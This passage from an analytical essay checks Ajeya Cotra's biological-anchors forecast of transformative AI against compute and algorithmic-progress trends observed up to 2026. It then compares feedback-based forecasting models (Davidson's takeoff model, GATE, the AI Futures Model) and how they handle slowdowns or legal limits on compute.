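Cotra's forecast for 2025, the first checkpoint, was close. She projected a budget of $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10^26. Each input also looks right on its own. At the 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar calculated earlier for rented H100s, Grok 4's compute would cost about $0.9 billion, or more if its reinforcement learning used the chips less efficiently.

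Her 2022 revision did worse on this test. She raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18 because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid only a third to a half of list prices, and developers were getting more computation out of each chip. At that rate, the old budget would have bought a training run with nearly eight times the compute of Grok 4's, though she had also become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on one run by 2025.

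The comparison is different for growth rates, which matter more when forecasting a date decades away. Alexander compared them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using an update of a later model by John Crox, who took his figures from Epoch AI. The table below compares Cotra's assumptions with estimates from Epoch AI and others.

| Input | Cotra's yearly growth after 2025 | Observed yearly growth |
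|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4× | 1.9× for AI clusters, 3× for the largest run's hardware |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | about 1.35× |
| Length of the run | no separate term | 1.4× |
| Training compute | 1.9× | 3.6× to 5× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | about 3×, with estimates from 1.6× to 6× and higher |
| Effective compute | 2.3× to 2.6× | 10.7× to 12× |

The observed 3.6 comes from Alexander's column for Epoch AI. It is roughly the product of growth in cluster costs (1.9), price-performance (1.35) and run length (1.4). Multiplying 3.6 by algorithmic progress of 3.0 gives his total of about 10.7. The 12 comes from rounding training compute growth to 4. Using Epoch AI's fivefold estimate for frontier language models instead would give 15.

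Alexander is only partly fair in counting run length as a factor that Cotra ignored. Forecasters need a separate term for run length when they start from the price of hardware, but Cotra started from the cost of the training run. Renting hardware for a run that lasts 40% longer costs 40% more, so a correct projection of her budget would already include the increase in run length. Adding a run-length term to her model would count the same growth twice.

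Alexander suggests treating the Epoch AI column as the "real" answer, but published estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of four or more. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, total growth would be 5.8-fold a year with 1.6-fold annual algorithmic progress and 22-fold with 6-fold progress.

### Whether the original assumption was 2.5 or 3.6

Alexander writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year. He probably used the wrong number, because earlier in his essay 3.6 is the *observed* yearly growth in training compute, before counting algorithmic progress. The settings of Davidson's model give about 2.5. Cotra's inputs give between 2.3 and 2.6, since she has spending doubling every two years, the price of compute halving every 2.5 years and compute requirements halving every 2 to 3.5 years.

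She expected faster growth at first, with the budget for the largest run rising from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. Combined with her other inputs, that makes effective compute grow about fourfold a year. So 3.6 is fairly close for her first five years, but 2.5 is the better figure for the decades that determine her forecast date.

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and a requirement of 10^35 lies in the middle of Cotra's range for neural networks. Crossing those 12 orders of magnitude takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(growth) years:

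| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

This little table recovers Cotra's median of 2050 and comes within two years of the 2030 that Davidson's model gives with Epoch AI's figures.

Whether the original total was 2.5 or 3.6 also affects how much of the forecast's error is due to algorithmic progress. Alexander holds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. If the total was 3.6, he is right, because raising algorithmic growth from 1.3 to 3 makes the total 8.3 and the date 2033. If it was 2.5, the same correction gives 5.8 and a date of 2036, while correcting only training compute gives 4.7 and 2038. With 2.5, the better-supported figure, underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for a bit under 60% of the shortfall on a logarithmic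 scale, and underestimated growth in training compute accounts for the rest.

### How algorithmic progress came out so low

Cotra relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the landmark 2012 system. The most efficient needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. A second source, on six other kinds of algorithm, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

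She then lengthened these times because, she argued, researchers had worked directly on image classification but could not do the same with a transformative task that no system can yet do. Such a task might also need separate progress in vision, language and movement.

The adjustment seemed reasonable, but it moved the date in the wrong direction. The unadjusted halving time of 16 months means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. Using that rate in the calculation above would have cut the 30 years by about six. Most of the error would have remained, because even that rate was far below later estimates for language models. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already found the large improvements, and that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks.

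Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that she also spent little time on compute prices and spending, with most of her effort going into the distribution of required compute. That distribution seemed to be the part that needed the work because it spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

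### A tournament's answers to the same questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar (2023) converted some of their answers into inputs for Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

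| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
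| Resulting chance of affording the compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |

Using the superforecasters' values with Cotra's own distribution of requirements moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. The doubling time of spending contributed more to the delay than any other input.

The superforecasters' spending forecasts were far too low. Hadshar found that by mid-2023 a training run had already cost more than they forecast for 2024. OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs of released models in 2024, 14 times what the superforecasters had expected the largest run anywhere to cost. The doubling time they forecast was also far too long. It implies spending growth of about 30% in three years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those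 figures cover the whole company rather than a single run, but no plausible change in the share going to training would explain the difference. Cotra's spending forecast was too low as well, but by much less.

The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra. They expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.6 years, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.54 a year. That is above Cotra's 1.2 to 1.4 but only about half the usual estimate of 3. It happens to be close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured in small models. The comparison with Cotra is imperfect because the superforecasters were asked only about image classification up to 2030, while she deliberately assumed slower progress for transformative AI.

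Neither Cotra's nor the superforecasters' forecast of FLOP per dollar is clearly more accurate, because the result depends on which costs are counted. Hadshar judged that Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of hardware prices already showed both forecasts to be inaccurate, though Cotra's revised value was closer. An H100 that costs $30,000 and runs at full peak speed for four years performs about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, almost exactly Cotra's revised value. A developer who rents the chip and gets 30% of peak speed pays about eight times as much per FLOP, which brings FLOP per dollar close to the superforecasters' value and Cotra's original one. The tournament asked about retail prices, so the superforecasters' answer was wrong, though it is a decent estimate of FLOP per dollar in training.

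When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% for transformative AI by 2070, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. They evidently didn't accept the rest of the model. Their low forecast of spending may reflect the same skepticism, since anyone who doubts that more compute will produce transformative AI has less reason to expect companies to pay for that compute.

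### Do the anchors measure anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the anchors had no known connection to what AI needs. According to Alexander's 2022 review, he argued that AI training lies somewhere between evolution's blind search and a child's efficient learning, and that new paradigms should move it towards the child's end. The method would therefore tend to overestimate the time left until advanced AI. The two ends differ by 17 orders of magnitude in compute, or 43 years at Cotra's growth rate.

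Alexander replies that the strange anchors didn't matter because the high and low ones cancel out, and a model with only the medium-horizon hypothesis gives nearly the same dates. He concedes this may have been luck.

The cancellation works because the hypotheses below the medium horizon have a combined weight of 35%, as do those above it, including "none of these". The median therefore has to fall near the middle of the medium-horizon distribution, whatever the evolution figure is. (Alexander quotes that figure as 10^45, ten thousand times Cotra's, but this doesn't affect his argument.) So the agreement between the full model and the stripped-down one results from how Cotra divided her confidence and doesn't independently support either.

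Critics of Alexander's defence argue that averaging helps when several methods estimate the same quantity and each has its own random error, but not when the process that produced the anchors is unsound. They see the calculation dominated by nematodes as a reason to doubt the other numbers too. This criticism of the cancellation argument seems right. It is less damaging to the medium-horizon hypothesis, which extrapolates from how real neural networks scale and doesn't depend on the nematode calculation.

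Alexander also tries to check the horizons against METR's results. He considers the shortest anchor ruled out because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and are progressing through tasks that take hours. But METR measures the tasks that a finished system can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the length of experience in each training example. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, a model that learns mostly by predicting what comes next could still learn to carry out long tasks. Language models have largely been trained this way. If anything, their progress to tasks of hours or days is evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis, under which training requires less compute, although the recent growth of reinforcement learning on longer tasks makes the comparison less clear.

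Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, makes a more modest case for the method. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for bounding AI timelines. A bound depends less on the anchors than a median does, but just as much on the compute projection. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, effective compute would reach the evolution figure in about 2065 at Cotra's growth rate and in about 2038 at 10.7x a year, if growth could continue that long.

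### Paradigms, Moore's law and fixed values

Yudkowsky also expected an unforeseen paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, because the compute AI needed under it could hardly be measured in terms of earlier methods. If deep learning were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find something better.

Alexander judged that no such shift had happened by February 2026. He treats the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend. The critics answer that these models are the kind of development Yudkowsky meant, because they let capability rise quickly without the usual jump in training compute, as with GPT-5. Others defend Cotra on the grounds that longer reasoning soon becomes expensive, so it moves progress ahead by a couple of years, but capability still depends on training compute in the long run.

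How much this counts against Cotra depends on what one wanted from the model. It can account for reasoning models after the fact, as a burst of algorithmic progress, without abandoning effective compute as a measure. But it assumed a constant halving time for required compute, so it could not have predicted the burst. The forecast date moved earlier because deep learning succeeded sooner than expected, so Yudkowsky's either-or argument held up better than his prediction of a new paradigm. However, that argument indicated only the direction of the error and not its size, so it could not have replaced the forecast.

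The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model adds little but complexity to Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation. If prices keep falling indefinitely, even an absurd amount of compute eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that continued price falls are one background assumption among many, and that the model is informative if we grant them.

Given these growth rates, cheaper compute supplies about 30% of the logarithmic growth in Cotra's effective compute after 2025. The share rises to about half once spending reaches its cap in the early 2040s, so nostalgebraist has a good case about the second half of the century. Cheaper compute supplied about 13% of the logarithmic growth that actually occurred. Nostalgebraist's main argument has held up less well than his passing complaint that Cotra had based her algorithmic forecast on a single paper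 about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong things.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra used fixed values for the price and efficiency trends instead of distributions that change over time, which made the model overconfident. It gave a probability of only about 8% that the compute would be affordable by 2030, and Davidson's model with updated inputs predicts AGI close to that year. Alexander thinks that using distributions might have led to a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithms.

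Wider distributions would have helped, but maybe not enough. The fastest progress in Cotra's evidence was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9-fold growth a year. Including that rate would have put some weight on dates around 2041. To reach the early 2030s, she would have had to allow for faster progress than any she had found.

### The part that remains untested

These checks concern only the right-hand side of Cotra's inequality, the compute that people can afford. Hadshar notes that the model is very sensitive to the other side, the compute required. Lowering the requirement from 10^35 to 10^30 brings the date forward by more than 12 years if affordable compute grows 2.5x a year, and by about five years if it grows 10.7x a year. Alexander writes that better inputs would have produced a valuable forecast, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so he is comparing the corrected date with what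 people in 2026 expect.

Recent training runs have begun to provide a test of the distribution's lower end, similar to the one Cotra applied with AlphaStar. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP were equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even at the slow rate of 1.57-fold a year, they were equivalent to 5 × 10^27. Both figures are above the lifetime hypothesis's median of 10^27, and no economic transformation has followed. This counts against the lifetime hypothesis, to which Cotra had given a probability of only 5%.

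The short-horizon hypothesis, with a median of 10^31, is the next to be tested. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute passes that median in 2027 if algorithms improve threefold a year, and in about 2029 at the slow rate. It passes 10^35 between 2031 and 2035. If transformative AI does not appear at 10^31, weight would shift towards the longer horizons, as it did when AlphaStar was not transformative at 10^23. However, outsiders may not know when a developer has reached 10^31.

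## Models in which capability feeds back into research and investment

Cotra's model allows about $500 billion for the largest training run of 2050, regardless of what AI can do by then. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates that AI doing a fifth of the world's cognitive work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year, enough to pay for that training run in less than three weeks. If AI could do that much by 2050, developers would be unlikely to keep to Cotra's budget. A forecast that fixes its inputs in advance can therefore contradict itself, because the capability it predicts would have changed those inputs.

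Better models could feed back into AI progress in two ways. They earn more revenue, which attracts investment and pays for more compute. They also speed up research, including research on AI itself, so algorithms improve faster even without faster growth in compute.

This kind of feedback is hard to detect at first. In the toy example at the start, effective compute grew by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude added 10 points to the score. Suppose each order of magnitude gained also raises the growth rate by 10% of its original value. After one year the score is 61.4 instead of 60.8, a difference too small for any benchmark to detect. After three years it is 88 instead of 82, and after ten years effective compute has grown by 19 orders of magnitude instead of 11.

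### When an input can stay outside the model

An input is *exogenous* if its path does not respond to the capability being forecast. In the econometrics paper *Exogeneity* (1983), Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard argued that this everyday idea covers several different conditions, and that the forecaster's purpose determines which one matters.

| Purpose | Condition | How it can fail for AI |
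|---|---|---|
| Estimating the link from past data | Weak exogeneity: the way the input came about carries no information about the link | Labs with better algorithms choose larger training runs |
| Forecasting several years ahead from a given input path | Strong exogeneity: weak exogeneity, and past outputs do not affect the input | Good models attract investment for the next round |
| Predicting the effect of changing the input | Super exogeneity: weak exogeneity, and a link that survives the change | Developers who face a compute limit change how they train |

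The last condition addresses the *Lucas critique*. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the new policy. In the standard example, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment looked stable in old data, but when governments tried to exploit it, workers and firms came to expect higher inflation and the trade-off largely disappeared.

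Feedback also makes a condition like "if compute grows fourfold a year" ambiguous, because it could mean that we observe this growth or that someone causes it. If we learn that compute quadrupled every year until 2030, we can infer that investors probably liked the models they saw along the way, which is another reason to expect high capability. We can't infer this if a government forced the growth. Whitfill and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting their proportionality result to the period before AI starts to drive its own progress.

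### Davidson's takeoff speeds model

Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year.

Like Cotra, he measures the compute required in terms of 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10^36 FLOP of effective compute and 20% automation needs 10^32. This gap of four orders of magnitude is the model's most distinctive number, but he says a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders is plausible.

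There is little evidence for the size of the gap between the training compute needed for AI to do 20% of the work and the compute needed for it to do all of it. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which suggests about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude. If the last tasks require training on experiences that last months instead of seconds, the gap is more than five. But if companies find it difficult to automate only part of a job, AI may need to be nearly good enough to do the whole job before it does 20% of the work, which would make the gap smaller.

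To find out how quickly AI crosses the gap, Davidson splits effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest run

Davidson makes software and hardware progress depend on research, whereas Cotra projected each factor separately. He estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and each doubling of cumulative hardware research produces about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. So if cumulative software research grows 25% a year, software efficiency grows about 31% a year.

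AI then takes over part of the research. If it automates a fraction f of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and the work done each year increases by a factor of at least

1 ÷ (1 − f)

Output rises further because AI systems can do far more of the automated tasks than people did. The remaining human tasks hold it back, and Davidson's best guess puts the upper limit at the cube of this factor:

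| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in research | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25× | 2× |
| 50% | 2× | 8× |
| 75% | 4× | 64× |

Automating research has little effect over the first fifth and a very large effect over the last quarter. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary, uses the same kind of equation for software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. Economic growth therefore also feeds back into spending on compute. The supply of human labour follows a fixed path.

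In Davidson's model, investment responds to capability mainly at one threshold, when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks and the world "wakes up" to its potential. The labour and capital in hardware research then grow about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the largest training run's share of the world's AI compute triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson describes these rules as hacky because the model has no investors who weigh costs against returns.

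In a simple calculation without any help from AI, crossing the gap takes eight years. Adding more realistic bottlenecks lengthens that to twelve years, and adding automation shortens it to five. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, the median crossing time was about three years, partly because the median gap was smaller. Half of the simulations reached full automation by 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 date from Cotra's model for the same requirements. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the middle 80% of the simulated dates ran from 2029 to beyond 2100.

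### Crox's rerun with newer data

In 2025, John Crox made two changes to the interactive version of the model, whose standard settings gave full automation around 2040. He reported the effect of each change separately.

| | Original estimate of current automation | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original growth in inputs | 2040 | 2032 |
| Updated growth in inputs | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The input update, based on Epoch AI's trends, raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year. To get threefold software progress a year, Crox kept Davidson's exponent of 1.25 and had research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. This conveniently reproduces the trend, but it does not establish that research effort actually grew that fast.

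The second change lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, to reflect the progress AI had already made. Crox estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and represented about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute (measured with 2022 algorithms). He derived the new requirement from this estimate and a gap of six orders of magnitude in effective compute between 1% and full automation.

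The dates near 2030 that people quote for the updated model therefore depend on both changes. Better data on compute and algorithms account for about half of the shift, and the rest comes from a judgment about what 2.5% automation looks like. Crox acknowledges that this judgment is hard to ground in data and considers 1% to 10% plausible. If the 2024 systems could automate only 1%, the requirement would be about 10^33, which adds less than a year at 12-fold annual growth. The width of the gap matters more, because two extra orders of magnitude add nearly two years at that pace and much longer if growth slows.

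Feedback has surprisingly little effect on the date of full automation in this version. Growing from 10^27 to 2 × 10^32 at a constant 12-fold a year takes about five years from the end of 2024, so without feedback, full automation would arrive in late 2029, only about a year later than in Crox's run. He found that AI contributes little to research until roughly the final year. After that, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years. The feedback equations therefore affect the forecast of what follows full automation far more than its date.

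### Objections to the model

Davidson lists many limitations of his model. He leaves out data as an input and assumes that companies deploy each new system without delay and that workers whose tasks AI takes over immediately move to other tasks. Delays would make progress slower than the model predicts, while a sudden breakthrough could let AI cross even a wide gap very quickly. He adjusted his probabilities in both directions.

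A less obvious problem is the curve that connects effective compute with automation. The model's code calculates the requirements for all other levels of automation from the requirement for full automation and the gap. With Davidson's settings, automating 5% of tasks takes about 10^30.6 FLOP. If the hardest tasks turn out to be 1,000 times harder than he thought, while 20% automation still takes 10^32 FLOP, the code stretches the whole curve and the requirement for 5% falls to 10^29.5 FLOP. The model's investment "wake-up" then comes about two and a half years earlier, solely because of the curve's shape.

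This could be fixed by rewriting a few lines of code. Davidson also claims that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier. This claim is harder to assess. It is true in the model because a wider gap lets weaker AI start helping with research sooner. In reality, takeoff might be slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, which would also reduce how much AI helps with research. In that case the claim fails, because changing one parameter alone doesn't represent what slowed the takeoff.

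### GATE and its optimising planner

In Davidson's model, investors react after AI has become useful. Epoch AI built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) around the possibility that investors instead act on what they expect AI to do later.

As *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, explains, the model has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. Spending on research raises hardware efficiency H and software efficiency S, and both follow an equation of this form:

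growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

This equation has the same form as the one for algorithmic progress in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, with φ in place of their β, except that it adds θ, which sets the general productivity of research. Unlike that forecast, GATE determines the spending itself. Better software improves every chip already in use, whereas better hardware helps only new chips. Building capacity faster also costs more per chip.

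The automation module uses effective compute to estimate how much work AI can do. Larger training runs let AI do more kinds of tasks, and the compute available for running AI determines how many "digital workers" can do them. Running a model for longer can partly make up for less training. For example, if a 100-fold increase in running compute substitutes for a tenfold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP can do the same tasks as one trained with 10^31 FLOP, but at a higher cost per task.

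The macroeconomic module combines digital workers, people and capital into output, some of which pays for the next round of investment. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest by choosing the whole path of saving, research and compute at once to maximise the present value of consumption.

To see why such a planner invests so much, suppose that full automation would double world output from $100 trillion a year, and that spending an extra $20 trillion now would achieve it in ten years instead of eleven. The extra $100 trillion of output in ten years' time is worth about $61 trillion today at a discount rate of 5% a year, so the planner invests. An investor who gives the plan a one-in-ten chance of working would value it at about $6 trillion and would not invest. Even a confident investor might refuse if most of the benefit went to other people.

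With its default settings, GATE immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the overview published with the paper, calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the results as precise predictions. Actual capital spending on AI was approaching 1% of world output in 2026. The overview also reports that economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%, and that most tasks become automatable within two decades even under conservative assumptions. But the model assumes that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate any task, and that AI without a body can fully replace human labour.

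Two optional additions to GATE make its planner more like real investors. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires and lets it learn from results. The other makes it undervalue research whose benefits go to others. Both can reduce early spending. Users can also adjust these additions to indirectly shape the investment path considerably, so a realistic path does not by itself show that GATE models investors correctly.

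Investors' expectations also complicate the evidence for a link between compute and capability. If investors correctly foresee better models, spending rises before capability does, just as it would if spending were the only cause of the improvement. We therefore cannot use the order of events to determine how much of the correlation arises because spending improves models and how much because expected improvements attract spending.

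### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model keeps the research feedback and drops the investment feedback. Its users supply the leading developer's compute and workforce as fixed series, and the model calculates software progress:

rate of change of S ∝ S^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

S is again software efficiency, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research taste is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Throughput depends on human and AI coding labour and on compute for experiments. Extra coders help less and less without extra chips to run their experiments. The resulting effective compute determines how much coding and research AI can do.

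The model's first milestone is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next stages are the automation of research taste and then the improvement of AI by AI. In the December 2025 version, AI Futures Project found that coding automation alone is eventually limited by the compute available for experiments, so a rapid takeoff usually requires quickly improving taste. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, taste alone produced ever faster doublings of research speed in 38% of simulations.

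The same version shows how much the input series affect the forecast. With median settings, it forecasts a superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, in December 2031, whereas the group's previous model forecast one in January 2027. Slower projected growth in compute and labour accounted for about one year of the five-year difference, and adding experiment compute as an input accounted for about another. A weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone accounted for about two years.

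The group compares the model with measured progress by treating the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of log effective compute. In August 2026 they fitted the line to two numbers, a current score of 161 and a current rise of 15 points a year. If effective compute is growing 12-fold a year, each tenfold increase adds about 14 points. Because the line was fitted to the current score and rate of increase, its match with them is not evidence that the relationship will stay linear.

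### Three ways to anchor the Automated Coder

The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Cotra and Davidson started their estimates from the human brain. The AI Futures Project originally extrapolated METR's time horizon, and in August 2026 it added two alternative methods.

The weakness of the time horizon is that nobody knows how long it must be for AI to replace a company's coders. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. It is also unclear whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing the parameter for this could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

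The forecasters now give most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive around May 2028.

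The current value is in dispute. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 put it at about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates, the dates are as follows:

| Current uplift | Months to an uplift of 20 | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
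| 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 13 | September 2027 |

Even a very large disagreement about today's uplift changes the forecast date by less than three years, so uplift is a better basis for the forecast than the time horizon if the doubling time is right. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months because Anthropic's latest model was unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly in deference to colleagues.

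The remaining anchor is revenue. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index, and the forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company that has just built an Automated Coder. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute goes to customers. The model uses revenue only to estimate when the milestone will be reached, so higher revenue than expected doesn't lead the developer to buy more chips.

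Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the anchors share a compute series and software equations, and the same person chose their parameters. The forecasters say that, with one exception, they avoided looking at results while choosing parameters, and admit they may still have been biased towards their existing views.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, points out that the input series are rough and had not been updated since December, and that he had come to expect more capital spending since then. The August forecast therefore combines capability data from mid-2026 with older compute projections. It is also explicitly conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before August, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for government intervention.

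The model treats compute as a fixed series, so AI in the model cannot design better chips or speed up their production. Halstead corrected for this by hand, limiting the time from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at almost everything. For each simulation, he drew a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit.

### Halving compute growth, by slump or by law

Suppose that frontier training compute has been growing 4.5-fold a year and its logarithmic growth rate halves, so that it grows 2.1-fold. This might happen because investors pull out or because governments limit compute. The equations imply different treatments in each model:

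| Model | Investment slump | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | The user lowers spending growth, but it takes off again when AI can do 6% of tasks | The user caps the largest run, while research and chips keep improving |
| GATE | The user has to change something that makes the planner invest less | The planner moves money to software research, running AI or other capital |
| AI Futures Model | The user enters slower compute and labour series | The user enters a slower compute series, or restricts training runs |

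GATE calculates investment, so the user can't enter a slump directly and has to supply a cause, such as greater uncertainty, costlier chips or harder automation. This is inconvenient, but the recovery then depends on why investors left. In Davidson's model, investors return as soon as AI passes the 6% threshold, even if they left because of a financial crisis that is still going on.

The AI Futures Model accepts any compute path and gives the same answer whatever caused it, unless the user also changes the workforce. We can estimate the size of the effect with Kwa's simplified version, which has 8 parameters instead of 33:

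growth rate of S = k × (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research that AI has automated. As effective compute, C × S, increases, f rises along an S-shaped curve. People work only on the tasks that remain, so L is divided by 1 − f. Kwa assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. His median date for 99% automation is 2032.

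With each parameter at the midpoint of his range, the equations give early 2033. Halving the logarithmic growth of compute from January 2027 moves this to about 2038. The delay would be only about two years if software stayed on its original path. The rest comes from experimenters having less compute, which slows software progress and so postpones the point at which AI can help more. Halving workforce growth as well, as a slump might, adds less than a year. The feedback in this model therefore doesn't protect progress from a compute slowdown, because AI researchers also need compute.

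The effect of a legal limit depends on what it covers. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, freezing the size of the largest training run while experiments keep expanding cuts horizon growth to 49% of its previous rate, almost the same effect as halving the growth of all R&D compute. Since final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, a freeze could leave most of the company's chips free for research. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading training run separately, partly so that users can study such policies.

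The Lucas critique applies to the 49% because the figure relies on a link estimated while developers could train at any scale they could afford, and a freeze could change that link. Developers would then have much stronger reasons to improve small models, let models reason for longer and put the best researchers on efficiency, which would make capability grow faster than the old link predicts. But without large runs they might miss algorithms that work well only at scale, so capability could also grow more slowly. We can't tell from any of the three models which effect is larger, because each would need data from a period when a limit was in force.

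The cause of a slowdown in compute growth is evidence about capability. Investors are most likely to leave when new models disappoint them, in which case a forecaster should lower the estimated return to compute as well as the projected compute. Governments are most likely to impose limits when new models alarm them, which suggests that the return to compute is higher than expected. The same halving of compute growth can therefore justify different capability forecasts depending on its cause, even if the forecaster is certain how much compute will be available.

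## How errors in the inputs and in the link combine

Forecasters are never certain how much compute will be available, and they are also uncertain about its link to capabilities. A forecaster predicting METR's time horizon five years ahead might expect training compute to grow by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year (about 4.5-fold), or 3.25 orders of magnitude in total. If the error in that annual rate has a standard deviation of 0.15, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true rate lies between 0.50 and 0.80. A rate that is off by 0.15 puts compute off by 0.75 orders of magnitude after five years, a factor of 5.6.

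That margin of 0.15 is wider than the uncertainty in past growth alone. Epoch AI's 90% interval for compute growth in frontier language models, 4- to 6-fold a year, corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The rest allows for the chance that compute stops growing at its past rate.

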